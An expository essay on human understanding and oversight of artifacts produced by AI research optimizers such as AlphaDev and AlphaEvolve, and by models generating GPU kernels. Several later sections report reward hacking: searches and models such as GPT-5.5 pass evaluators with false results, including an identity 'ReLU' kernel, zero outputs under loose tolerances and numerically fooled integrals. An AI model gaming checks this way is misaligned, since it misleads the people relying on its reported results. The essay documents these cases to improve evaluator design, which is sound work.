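# Do people who direct narrow research optimizers still understand what is built?

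## What it means to understand something a machine designed

For decades, engineers and scientists have used computers to search for designs that nobody had thought of. Their discoveries include computer programs, electronic circuits, chip layouts, training rules for neural networks and parts of mathematical proofs. In most of this work, people decide what counts as a good result and write a test for it, and the machine looks for something that passes. Some newer AI systems also choose what to investigate, run the experiments and write up the findings. Either way, a person ends up responsible for something they did not design, and whether they understand it is a separate question from whether it works.

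### A search for a faster sorting routine

Suppose a programmer wants a faster way to put three numbers in order. Large sorting programs call such short routines repeatedly, so small savings add up. She could rewrite the routine by hand, or she could write a program to evaluate proposed routines. This program runs each routine on test lists, rejects it if any list comes out unsorted, and otherwise counts its instructions or times it. A second program generates routines, submits them to the first, and builds new ones from those that did best.

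The checking program is the *evaluator*. The *metric* is the number that the search minimizes, here the instruction count or the running time. The *artifact* is the output, here a short list of processor instructions; in other work it might be a circuit, a proof or a paper. The whole arrangement is a *narrow research optimizer*, a system that searches for candidates that score well on a goal and a check that people fixed beforehand.

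*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that wrote sorting routines. A neural network guided a search that added one instruction at a time, and the reward depended on how many test lists the program sorted correctly and on how short or fast it was. AlphaDev cut the routine for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17 and the one for five numbers from 46 to 42. The new routines were added to the LLVM version of the standard C++ library, which several million people use.

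An optimizer is narrow because people supply the goal and the check, and it does not have to use a learned search. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack used a much older kind of systematic search on an ordinary notebook computer, and report that it produced sorting routines about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev did. People also supply the goal and the check for Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Its users provide a question, criteria for evaluation and a first solution, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

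A *research agent* gets a looser brief. It is an AI system that chooses hypotheses, designs and runs experiments and interprets the results itself. Told only that the company's database is slow, it might settle on sorting as the culprit, invent a benchmark, run it, and report that a new routine cures the problem. The programmer now has to judge the choice of culprit, the benchmark and the reading of the results, as well as the routine. (The word "agent" causes some confusion here. Mankowitz and colleagues call AlphaDev an agent because reinforcement learning uses that word for any program that picks actions to earn a reward. AlphaDev chose instructions; it never chose the question.)

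### Verified and still unexplained

Verification means showing that an artifact meets a stated requirement, either by testing it on sample inputs or by formal proof. Sorting is unusually easy to verify. Three numbers can be ordered in only 13 ways, counting ties, so a routine that only compares and moves them can be tested on every case.

A routine for sorting longer lists can also be checked completely if it is a *sorting network*, a fixed sequence of steps that each compare the numbers in two positions and swap them if they are out of order. Hillis (1990) explains in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* that a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort anything. A complete check of a network with *n* inputs therefore needs only 2ⁿ tests. For 16 inputs that is 65,536 tests, which a computer can run quickly.

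Hillis, an inventor of parallel computers, chose the 16-input sorting network because people had repeatedly been wrong about it. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a method that needed 65 exchanges and conjectured that this was the minimum. Others reduced it to 63 in 1964, and then to 62 and 60 in 1969. Hillis used simulated evolution to breed networks. He scored each candidate by the share of test cases it sorted and let the better half reproduce with mutations, for up to 5,000 generations. The best network had 65 exchanges. When he also bred the test cases, rewarding those that exposed faults in the networks, the search found a network with 61, one more than the human record. The tests changed during the search, but the rule Hillis had set for passing them (sorted or not) did not.

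In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, Hillis recalled his early work evolving programs that sorted numbers perfectly. He could see every line of their code but could not explain why that sequence of instructions should work. This is one man's memory of work done decades earlier, and he does not mention how long he tried to find an explanation or whether anyone else did. Still, it shows that someone can make a program, read all of it and know it is correct without being able to explain why it works. Hillis went further and suggested that some things are too complicated for any story of cause and effect.

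Mathematicians had already had this argument over the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a stretch of border differ. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the question to October 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976. They first listed well over a thousand small patches of map and showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked each patch and confirmed that no such smallest map could contain it, so no map needs a fifth colour.

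Appel and Haken wrote that mathematicians who had not followed the work on the four-color theorem were rather dismayed by the proof, partly because it used a computer and partly because the computations made it longer than usual. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician must be able to go through it and check it. He held that nobody could do this with the four-color proof, which had a gap filled by a well-designed computer experiment. On this view, anyone who accepts the theorem has let an empirical finding into mathematics. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace the long dispute over whether such a computation is a proof or an experiment, and conclude that some of the alleged problems disappear when one looks at that distinction differently.

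Tymoczko's objection combines two worries. One is that the program might contain a mistake. That worry has shrunk a great deal, especially since 2005, when Georges Gonthier got a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, to accept the entire argument. The other is that the proof shows the theorem is true without explaining why, and more checking doesn't help with that. Some twenty years after the first proof, Robin Thomas, who had worked on a second, shorter computer proof, still called the result "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Mathematicians did understand the plan of the proof: why the list of patches is sufficient, and what the computer had to establish about each. But beyond the fact that each patch passes, they had no reason why all of them should, and that was what people most wanted to know.

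### Four questions

For the person in charge, understanding an artifact means being able to explain what it does, why it works, where it will fail, and how they would change it. They have to do this without help from the tool that made it, because the tool's explanation is one more output that somebody must check.

Knowing what an artifact does lets a person decide whether to use it and what to promise others about it. People get this wrong more easily than one might expect. Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had enumerated roughly 10³² programs and so proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three numbers. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) replied with a program of 14 instructions. That program contains a loop, so in case the claim covered only programs without jumps, Neri added one of 15 instructions that has none. The most likely explanation is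 that the enumeration covered only the limited set of instructions AlphaDev worked with, which doesn't include the table lookups Neri's program uses. AlphaDev's routine does sort, and if this explanation is right, the enumeration was sound too, but the claim about what it proved was too broad.

Knowing why a design works is useful beyond the case at hand. One of AlphaDev's savings, which Mankowitz and colleagues named the swap move, has a simple explanation. The last part of the classic routine puts the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C, in first place. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B must be the smallest of all three, and one instruction is unnecessary. The same arrangement appears in sorting networks of many sizes, and anyone who understands the reason can make the saving there too, without a new search for each size.

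The same reason shows where the trick fails. If someone takes the shortened part out of the routine and gives it the numbers 2, 3 and 1, so that B is larger than C, it returns 2, 3 and 2 by the formulas that Mankowitz and colleagues published, losing the 1. The older, longer version would have returned 1, 3 and 2, which is out of order but complete. No test of the whole routine could have revealed this, because that case never arises inside the routine. People who can answer "where will it fail?" know the limits of safe use and what to watch when they reuse a part or change its surroundings.

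Requirements usually change, so it matters whether people can modify an artifact. Neri's program of 15 instructions makes three comparisons, turns the outcomes into an index, and uses it to look up each number's position in a small table. Someone who knows this can make the program sort from largest to smallest by swapping the 0s and 2s in the table, without changing any instructions, while someone who has only the test results must set up the search again. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version and found that AlphaDev's routine took 7 to 29 per cent longer than it did across four combinations of compiler and processor, even though recent compilers turn his version into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. These are Neri's own timings of a single small routine, but they are enough to show that a shorter program need not be faster. Mankowitz and colleagues report that for code of this kind,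 shorter programs generally are faster.

Someone can answer some of the four questions without being able to answer the others. Hillis knew exactly what his programs did, and an exhaustive test would have shown that they sorted every list of the right length, but he could not explain why they worked. Within the stated requirement, verification can settle the first question and much of the third, and may do so better than any amount of insight. It does not show what happens outside the requirement.

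### What Drexler claimed

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest statement of the idea that people can hand over research and stay in charge of it. Drexler argued that developers can automate AI research piece by piece with specialised tools, each of which performs a bounded task. He called the end point comprehensive AI services, and contrasted it with a common picture of advanced AI as one general agent that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable. Progress could become very fast without any such agent, and people would move from technical work to "general task description and performance evaluation".

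Drexler distinguishes three human roles in research. *Participation* means acting inside the loop of proposing, building and testing, where a person may slow everything down. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results. *Monitoring* means watching things like information flows, resource use and the abilities of finished components, so that someone can step in. In his view, participation becomes optional, but competition for speed gives nobody a reason to abandon guidance or monitoring, because they happen outside the loop and need not delay it. He expected basic research to need relatively little guidance, and applications that affect the world to need a lot.

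He assumes that deep learning produces opaque systems and thinks it unwise to count on that changing. But he argues that people can have substantial understanding and control of a system at a higher level without understanding its internals, because they decide what information each component receives, what it is trained to do and what it exchanges with other components. A system that has never been exposed to language cannot write an encyclopedia article, whatever its internals. If a system that organises food production starts using services for making neurotoxins, people have reason for alarm even if nobody can read its code. Of the four questions, this kind of understanding answers what a system does and partly answers where it will fail, but it offers little on why a particular design works or how a person would change it.

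Drexler also did not claim that people stay in charge automatically. He expected the definition of new search spaces to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but did not say how long. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought somebody would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it.

His argument leaves open whether people can guide work without taking part in it. People often direct work they could not do themselves, and a manager can set a speed target for a sorting routine without knowing any assembly language. But somebody has to know which tests to write and when a claim goes beyond what those tests show, and the person who caught the error about 17 instructions could write the program himself. If judging results takes knowledge that people acquire only by participating, then making participation optional will eventually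 weaken guidance too.

### Three ways to lose it

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define overseeing research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. They list ways automation might widen the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. Results might be harder to follow, for instance if they use new mathematics. Automated researchers might produce more experiments, code and decisions than people can review. Researchers who do less hands-on work might lose the ground-level knowledge that lets them notice errors. Chan and colleagues present these as possibilities to measure. They also describe factors that could offset these effects, since AI systems leave extensive logs of their work and people freed from routine tasks could spend the time on oversight.

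Worries like these suggest three rival accounts of how people in charge lose their understanding, each with different predictions.

People may fail to understand what an optimizer builds because machine search finds individual artifacts that people cannot read. If so, a competent specialist with one artifact, no tool and plenty of time should still be unable to explain why it works or how to change it. The artifact must be compared with a human design of similar size and performance, since people write obscure code too. Hillis's memory of his sorting programs supports this explanation, while the swap move is evidence against it. Both are weak evidence, because researchers are more likely to publish an explanation they found than to report that they failed to find one.

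People may fail to understand what is built because there are too many artifacts to read, even if each one is readable. If so, their answers to the four questions should get worse as output rises and recover when it slows. People who cannot answer the questions about changes they approved last week should also be able to answer them when given an afternoon for each change. If the extra time makes no difference, volume was not the cause.

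Understanding may also survive both of these and be lost only when agents take over the research, because no person then works through the reasons for choosing one hypothesis and dropping another. A study could test this by keeping the artifacts and their number the same and varying who made the choices. Participants would answer questions about the research instead of the program: what the experiment tested, why the conclusion follows, where it would stop holding, and what to run next. If agents are the cause, people who delegated those choices should do worse than people who made the choices themselves and left only the search to an optimizer. If the second group does just as badly, the loss began earlier, when people stopped doing the work by hand, and the division of labour that Drexler proposed would not prevent it.

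## Setting the goal and the check before the search starts

Users of AlphaEvolve already work roughly as Drexler expected. They write a goal and a check, and the system rewrites a program thousands of times in search of a higher score. This division of labour can keep people informed only if writing the check teaches them something about the resulting program.

### One round of an AlphaEvolve search

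Before the search starts in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a program that runs, however crude, and marks the parts the system may rewrite. The user also provides the evaluator, which can return several scores and cannot be altered by the system.

In each round, the system draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or a relevant paper. A large language model replies with an edit, which gives a passage of existing code and its replacement. The system applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the new program and stores the program with its scores for later rounds to draw on. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

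Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* that a search can run for several days and generate tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. Nobody can read them all, so anything the evaluator does not measure has little effect on which programs the search keeps.

### Three gates

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, a guide for developers, divides the evaluator's work into three stages. *Validation* checks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's main logic. A program that fails gets a huge flat penalty, such as minus one trillion, and skips the remaining stages. *Verification* runs the program in an isolated environment and tests whether it works correctly. A program earns partial credit for each test it passes, so the search can build on one that nearly works.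 Only correct programs reach *evaluation*, which measures what the user wants to improve, such as speed or memory use. The evaluator then returns an overall score, the separate scores and penalties behind it, and any error messages, which go into later prompts.

The user has to combine all this into one score, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a correct routine for sorting three numbers loses one point per instruction, so AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine scores −17. An incorrect routine instead loses 10 points for each of the 13 possible orderings it gets wrong. A routine that fails on one ordering then scores −10 and ranks above AlphaDev's. If the penalty is 1,000 points per failure, incorrect routines with fewer failures still score higher than those with more, but they all rank below every correct routine with fewer than 1,000 instructions.

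### What the person has to know

Some evaluators are very simple. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) gives an example in which the candidate program proposes the centres of circles. The evaluator rejects malformed output, calculates the radius those centres allow and returns it as the score. The person writing it has to know what counts as a legal arrangement and how to calculate the radius accurately, but not how to find a good arrangement, just as someone can test whether a list is sorted without knowing how to sort it.

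Like the high-level understanding that Drexler described, this knowledge covers two of the four questions about an artifact: what it does and, in part, where it will fail. Bérczi makes a similar distinction. The mathematician designs a check whose scores reflect the intended mathematics, but afterwards still has to interpret what the search found and supply the proofs.

Knowing more about the problem still helps, though. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it always did much better when the user was an expert in the particular problem. One task was to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. The score was the square of the set's size divided by *n*, and lower was better. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers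 everything up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat it unaided, but reached 2.6390 after the researchers showed it code for a classical construction called a Singer difference set. An evaluator for this problem takes a few lines to write, and nothing in it would lead a user to Singer's construction.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

A system called Borg assigns incoming jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. Poor assignments leave resources unusable, because a machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job even if half its processors are idle. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the rule by which Borg ranks the machines. The evaluator was a simulator that ran each candidate rule on past workloads.

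The winning rule takes up a few lines of code. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and, other objectives aside, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so machines rank higher if the job would use up their processors and memory at the same rate. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, the formula gives these scores:

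| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 2 processors, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 4 processors, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |

An engineer can see why the machine with 64 GB comes last. The job would leave it with 2 processors and 56 GB, and much of that memory might go to waste. She can also see that multiplying the last two terms by a larger number would make balance count for more. And she can spot a possible failure, since the formula divides by zero if a job's memory request is zero, so some other part of the system has to handle such jobs. It is harder to explain why the emptier machine scores higher than the one with 2 processors and 8 GB, which the job would fit exactly, stranding nothing. She can't tell from the formula why that should help with Google's workloads. The evidence that the rule works comes from measurement.

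Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and it beat the existing rule. Google then introduced it everywhere and, by its own measurements, recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of its computing resources. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the rule had by then been in use for more than a year. A bad rule would have done only limited harm, because Borg applies the rule only to machines that it has already found able to run the job.

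The team could have used deep reinforcement learning, which would have put the rule inside a trained neural network. They chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was also easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, so they didn't have to give up performance for readability. This is one case that its makers chose to publish, but it counts against the idea that machine search tends to produce things people cannot read.

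### A fixed test of speeding up training code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger gains but gives less evidence on whether anyone could explain them. Each time the company releases a new version of its AI model Claude, it gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude can do far more open-ended work, but in this test it acts as a narrow research optimizer.

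In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the original code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times faster.

Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, because the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, are more informative, but they compare only speed. In a working day, a colleague could have written the version that runs 4 times faster, and could presumably explain it. Anthropic doesn't say how far that colleague would get with more time, or whether its researchers could explain the version that runs 52 times faster.

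### High scores for the wrong thing

Sometimes a search raises the metric without serving the purpose behind it, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The metric may be a poor stand-in for the purpose, as when someone wants speed but counts instructions. Or the evaluator may miscalculate the metric for an unusual candidate that the search finds. One mathematician told Bäuerle and colleagues that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. If an evaluator relies on the length that the list returns, a program like this can get any score. An evaluator that counts the items itself would prevent this.

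Georgiev and colleagues ran into a subtler fault in the very first problem they attempted. Take a function *f*, slide a copy of it sideways by a distance *t*, multiply the two together and measure the area under the product. Do this for every *t* from 0 to 1 and keep the smallest area. The goal is to make this smallest area as large as possible compared with the square of the total area under *f*:

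min₀≤ₜ≤₁ ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x* ÷ (∫ |*f*(*x*)| d*x*)²

Mathematicians had already reached about 0.37 and proved that no function can exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the areas numerically, using the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and it always ended up suggesting a highly irregular one for which the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high. The mistake was obvious because the score exceeded the proven limit, but on a problem without a known limit, somebody would have needed another reason to be suspicious.

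Georgiev and colleagues did not repair this evaluator, but they say they would try allowing only bounded step functions with steps of equal width, which had worked in several similar problems. This should help because the area under the product changes linearly as *t* moves from one multiple of the step width to the next, so its smallest value must lie at one of those multiples or at an end of the range. The evaluator can calculate the area exactly at these few points and no longer miss a lower value between sample points. However, the search can only come as close to the best function as steps of that width allow.

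Rounding causes similar trouble. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 leaves it unchanged. In one problem the evaluator had to find the last place where a curve crosses zero, and rounding can hide a shallow crossing. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator they describe as leaky, which used ordinary arithmetic, with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they needed extra digits and exact fractions to define the evaluator at all.

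An approximate score can also be good enough if a proof shows that a close enough score guarantees an exact solution. Georgiev and colleagues looked for the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions without overlapping. Their evaluator added up the overlaps between all pairs, but rounding often kept the total from reaching exactly zero. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, a simple mathematical argument showed that the arrangement could be turned into one with no overlaps. The search found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

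### When a model drafts the check

The best argument that writing the check keeps people informed is that all these repairs taught them something. Someone who finds a loophole has to say more exactly what they want, and learns one way candidates go wrong. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking". They followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and saw them start short runs, look at the results, change the specification and start again.

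But these mathematicians did not have to write their own evaluators. They could describe a problem in ordinary language, and an AI assistant would draft the starting program, the evaluator and code to draw pictures of the results. A second model then searched the draft for known loopholes. Some participants rarely wrote code, and one said they would have got nowhere if they had had to write the code themselves. Another had only just discovered that they could edit the setup by hand. Asking the assistant to update one function sometimes broke the rest of the evaluation code. Although the second model caught many common loopholes, reward hacks still appeared often during searches.

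There is good evidence from 2026 that models draft evaluators for real research, but no figure for how often. Bäuerle and colleagues don't count how many evaluators a model drafted, or how many of those the mathematicians read. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, but doesn't separate tests from other code.

A mathematician may not need to read the evaluator's code to understand the requirement. The participants tried out each draft before a full run and looked at its scores and pictures. An expert can often see from a picture that a construction is wrong, but a picture is less likely to reveal a rounding error or a badly estimated integral. We can't tell from the study how much the participants understood, because nobody tested whether they could explain their own evaluators. The study relied on interviews, messages and usage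 records, and the researchers were assessing their own company's product.

Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, describe a safer way to let a model work on the check. They wanted a "gadget", a small network with weighted connections that fits into an existing proof about how hard a problem is to approximate. Checking each candidate took a lot of computing, so they also had AlphaEvolve improve the checking program, which made it 10,000 times faster. The search could then explore larger gadgets, including one with 19 nodes that improved on the best known result. They verified the final gadgets with the original brute-force program. A mistake in the faster program could therefore have wasted time or made the search miss a good gadget, but it could not have put a false theorem into the paper, so the researchers only had to understand the original program and the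 proof around it.

The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. People who write a check, or test one hard enough to find its faults, learn what the artifact does and some of the places where it fails. People who only approve a drafted check learn much less, because the check is then another machine-made program they have to trust. They can lose understanding this way even if the artifact is readable and no agent has chosen the research question.

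### Decisions for the person in charge

Before a run starts, the director has to choose a metric that rewards partial success, because a search makes little progress if almost every candidate gets the same score. One participant in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. Counting only complete solutions didn't guide the search, because it didn't distinguish near misses from poor attempts. The participant considered giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that the 99 per cent case is very different from the 100 per cent case. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing incomplete solutions with a heavy penalty for each missed edge. Giving partial credit makes the search easier but moves the metric further from the purpose, so the director should also keep a strict count of complete solutions.

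The director also has to decide what to hold back for a final test. This was recent workloads for the scheduling rule, half of the input sizes for a kernel that Novikov and colleagues tuned, and the slow checking program for the gadgets. The search must get no feedback from this test. A director can break that rule without noticing if she adjusts the setup every time a candidate fails and then reruns the same test, because this gradually fits the search to the test. After a few rounds she needs new data or a check that covers every case.

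Asking for readable output can make the results worse. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for ways to overlap *n* thin triangles so that together they cover as little area as possible. When it searched separately for each *n*, it beat a known construction within an hour or two. When they asked it for a concise, human-readable method that worked for any *n*, its first attempts did worse than the known construction, especially for large *n*. It did better after they suggested that construction as a starting point.

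AlphaEvolve users can also have a language model grade each candidate for qualities such as simplicity and add that grade to the candidate's other scores. The search can then exploit this grade too, and Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap models among the loopholes they encountered. A better test is to ask an engineer to make a small change to the winning program by hand.

Whether to require readable code depends on how the artifact will be used. An arrangement of 593 spheres is a fixed list of positions that anyone can check, so the program that found it hardly needs to be readable. But a scheduling rule may run for years while the jobs and machines change, and engineers will have to repair it when something goes wrong. For that kind of artifact, the director should ask for readable code before the search begins, because otherwise the search may produce only unreadable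 candidates.

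## Checking a fast kernel that nobody has read

The case for leaving code unread is strongest for kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). AI models run the same kernels over and over, so a faster one saves money immediately. Few people can read a kernel, but a computer can score one in seconds.

### One line to specify, 300 lines to run

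In PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, multiplying two matrices takes one line. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel of about 300 lines that does the same job. Each group of 32 threads computes one tile of the answer. The threads copy slabs of the two matrices into shared memory, pass them to circuits that multiply small blocks, and repeat this 16 times. Neither the tile nor the sum is named in the code. A reader has to work them out from register numbers and memory addresses while remembering that 32 threads are running at once.

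*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the skill of writing efficient kernels rare and highly sought after. People and models also have few examples to learn from, because companies keep most of their best kernels private. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) compares a public collection of 18,162 kernel examples with one of more than 96 million Python samples.

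Scoring a kernel takes none of this skill. The line of PyTorch already gives the right answer, so a program can run it and the kernel on the same numbers, compare their outputs and time each one. This makes the search cheap. Lange and colleagues estimate that their search cost about $5 in model fees per kernel and took less than two hours on four GPUs.

### A reference, a tolerance and a timer

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical check, which has the same gates as an AlphaEvolve evaluator. A program compiles the kernel, runs it on test inputs and compares its output with PyTorch's. If the outputs are close enough, the program runs the kernel three times to warm up the processor, then times ten more runs and averages them.

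The outputs can't be expected to match exactly. Because of rounding, adding a million numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and a fast kernel usually does add them in a different order. If the reference gives *r*, the check accepts an output *y* when

|*y* − *r*| ≤ *τ* + *τ*|*r*|

where *τ* is the tolerance, usually 0.001 in this study. If *r* is 2, anything from 1.997 to 2.003 passes. But if *r* is 0.0005, an output of 0 passes too, so on a task where every right answer is that small, a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. This is a real problem. KernelBench, the standard benchmark for AI-written kernels, has 250 tasks, and Lange and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found flaws in about 40 of them, including outputs this small.

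With a stricter tolerance, the check can reject sound kernels that add up long lists. This is why the share of single-operation tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99 to 83 per cent when Zhang, Yu and colleagues lowered the tolerance to 0.0001. No kernel had changed, but the average speed of GPT-5.5's accepted kernels rose from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's because most of the rejected ones were slow.

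### What random inputs can miss

Suppose a kernel gives a wrong answer on 1 input in 1,000, and the check tries five random inputs. The chance that all five miss the fault is 0.999⁵, or 99.5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, the check needs 2,995 inputs, the smallest *n* that brings 0.999ⁿ down to 0.05. For any small fault rate, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by that rate.

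| Inputs that reveal the fault | Chance it survives five tests | Tests for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9995% | about 3 million |

An "input" here is a whole array, which may contain more than a billion numbers, so a fault that affects one number in 1,000 will show up in the first test. The arithmetic also depends on the tests drawing on the same range of inputs as real use, and often they don't. The standard check uses random numbers between 0 and 1. One of its tasks is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. GPT-5.5 submitted a kernel that returned its input unchanged for arrays of the size used in the test. None of the 1.6 billion numbers in the test array was negative, so the kernel passed with a speed-up of 374 times, and it would have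 passed three million more tests of the same kind.

Other faults depend on timing. In a *data race*, one thread uses a memory cell while another may be writing to it, and the result can depend on which thread acts first. The 300-line kernel needs an instruction that makes its threads wait for each other before they overwrite a slab. Zhang, Nie and colleagues point out that the kernel could pass every test without this instruction, because the threads may happen to finish in the right order on a particular GPU.

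### Passing without doing the work

Lange and colleagues ran into false passes in their own search. One language model translates the PyTorch code into a working kernel, and a group of models then proposes eight rewrites at a time. Models given three separate prompts check the rewrites for errors in compilation, memory access and numerical accuracy, and the four most promising are tested on a GPU. On 200 KernelBench tasks, the resulting kernels were on average 3.13 times faster than PyTorch. They also did much better than those of Kevin-32B, a model that other researchers had trained specially for this work. But some kernels had passed with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and when Lange and colleagues excluded the tasks with loopholes, the average speed-up fell to 1.49 times.

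Some of these kernels skipped work, which the test could not detect. Others relied on the particular inputs or model weights in the test. Three further tasks, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues removed, were themselves faulty because the right answer is zero for any input. One reduces each row to its largest number and then subtracts the average of that single number, which is the number itself. GPT-5.5's kernels for these tasks correctly returned zeros and ran 34 to 235 times faster than PyTorch. Whoever approved the tasks had not noticed that their few readable lines of PyTorch always compute zero.

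Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings and measures its speed in more than one way. They also tested their model verifiers on sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty. The verifiers were right about compilation 82 per cent of the time, about memory 80 per cent and about numerical accuracy 73 per cent, where guessing would score 50. That is good enough for a first filter, and for the forward pass (the main direction of computation), the share of proposals that worked on the GPU rose from 55–70 per cent to 80–85 per cent. But the verifiers cannot replace the GPU test, because they misjudged numerical accuracy more than a quarter of the time.

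A false pass does more harm when the score is also used to train the model, as it was when Tehrani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5. An incorrect kernel earned nothing. A correct one that ran *s* times as fast as the output of PyTorch's own compiler earned

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s* − 0.8))

This gives a reward of 0.55 for matching the compiler's speed, 0.77 for twice the speed and 0.985 for five times. A false 100-fold speed-up gets hardly more reward than a real fivefold one, but still nearly twice as much as a genuine kernel that only matches the compiler. Each such reward makes the model more likely to cheat again. Tehrani and colleagues added a program that analyses which parts of the code can ever run, and a language model that checks for cheating.

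### A fairer comparison and hidden tests

Zhang, Yu and colleagues gave seven models the remaining 247 KernelBench tasks. Each model had five attempts per task, with no feedback, and only its fastest correct kernel counted. Their corrected benchmark, KernelBench-Verified, makes two changes to how these kernels are judged.

One correction turned on a setting in the PyTorch code that the kernels had to beat. Recent NVIDIA processors have circuits that multiply matrices much faster by keeping slightly fewer digits. PyTorch uses them for ordinary 32-bit numbers only if this setting is on, and KernelBench had left it off. A kernel could therefore look like a breakthrough just by calling NVIDIA's own library with the circuits turned on.

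The other change was a set of hidden tests. A kernel must give correct answers on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 caught the most failures, including the false ReLU. The other two caught what look like honest mistakes. One kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which saves a pass through the data. The algebra is right, but when the two quantities are nearly equal, subtracting them can leave mostly rounding error. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and reached 0.236 when they were tripled.

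The kernels from GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the old check but only 0.88 times under the new one. Under the new check, no model's kernels were faster than PyTorch on average at any of the three difficulty levels.

Most of the lost speed-up had come from the unfair comparison, and many of the kernels that lost their advantage gave correct answers. On tasks that chain several operations together, the corrected baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the corrected baseline lowered it to 0.90.

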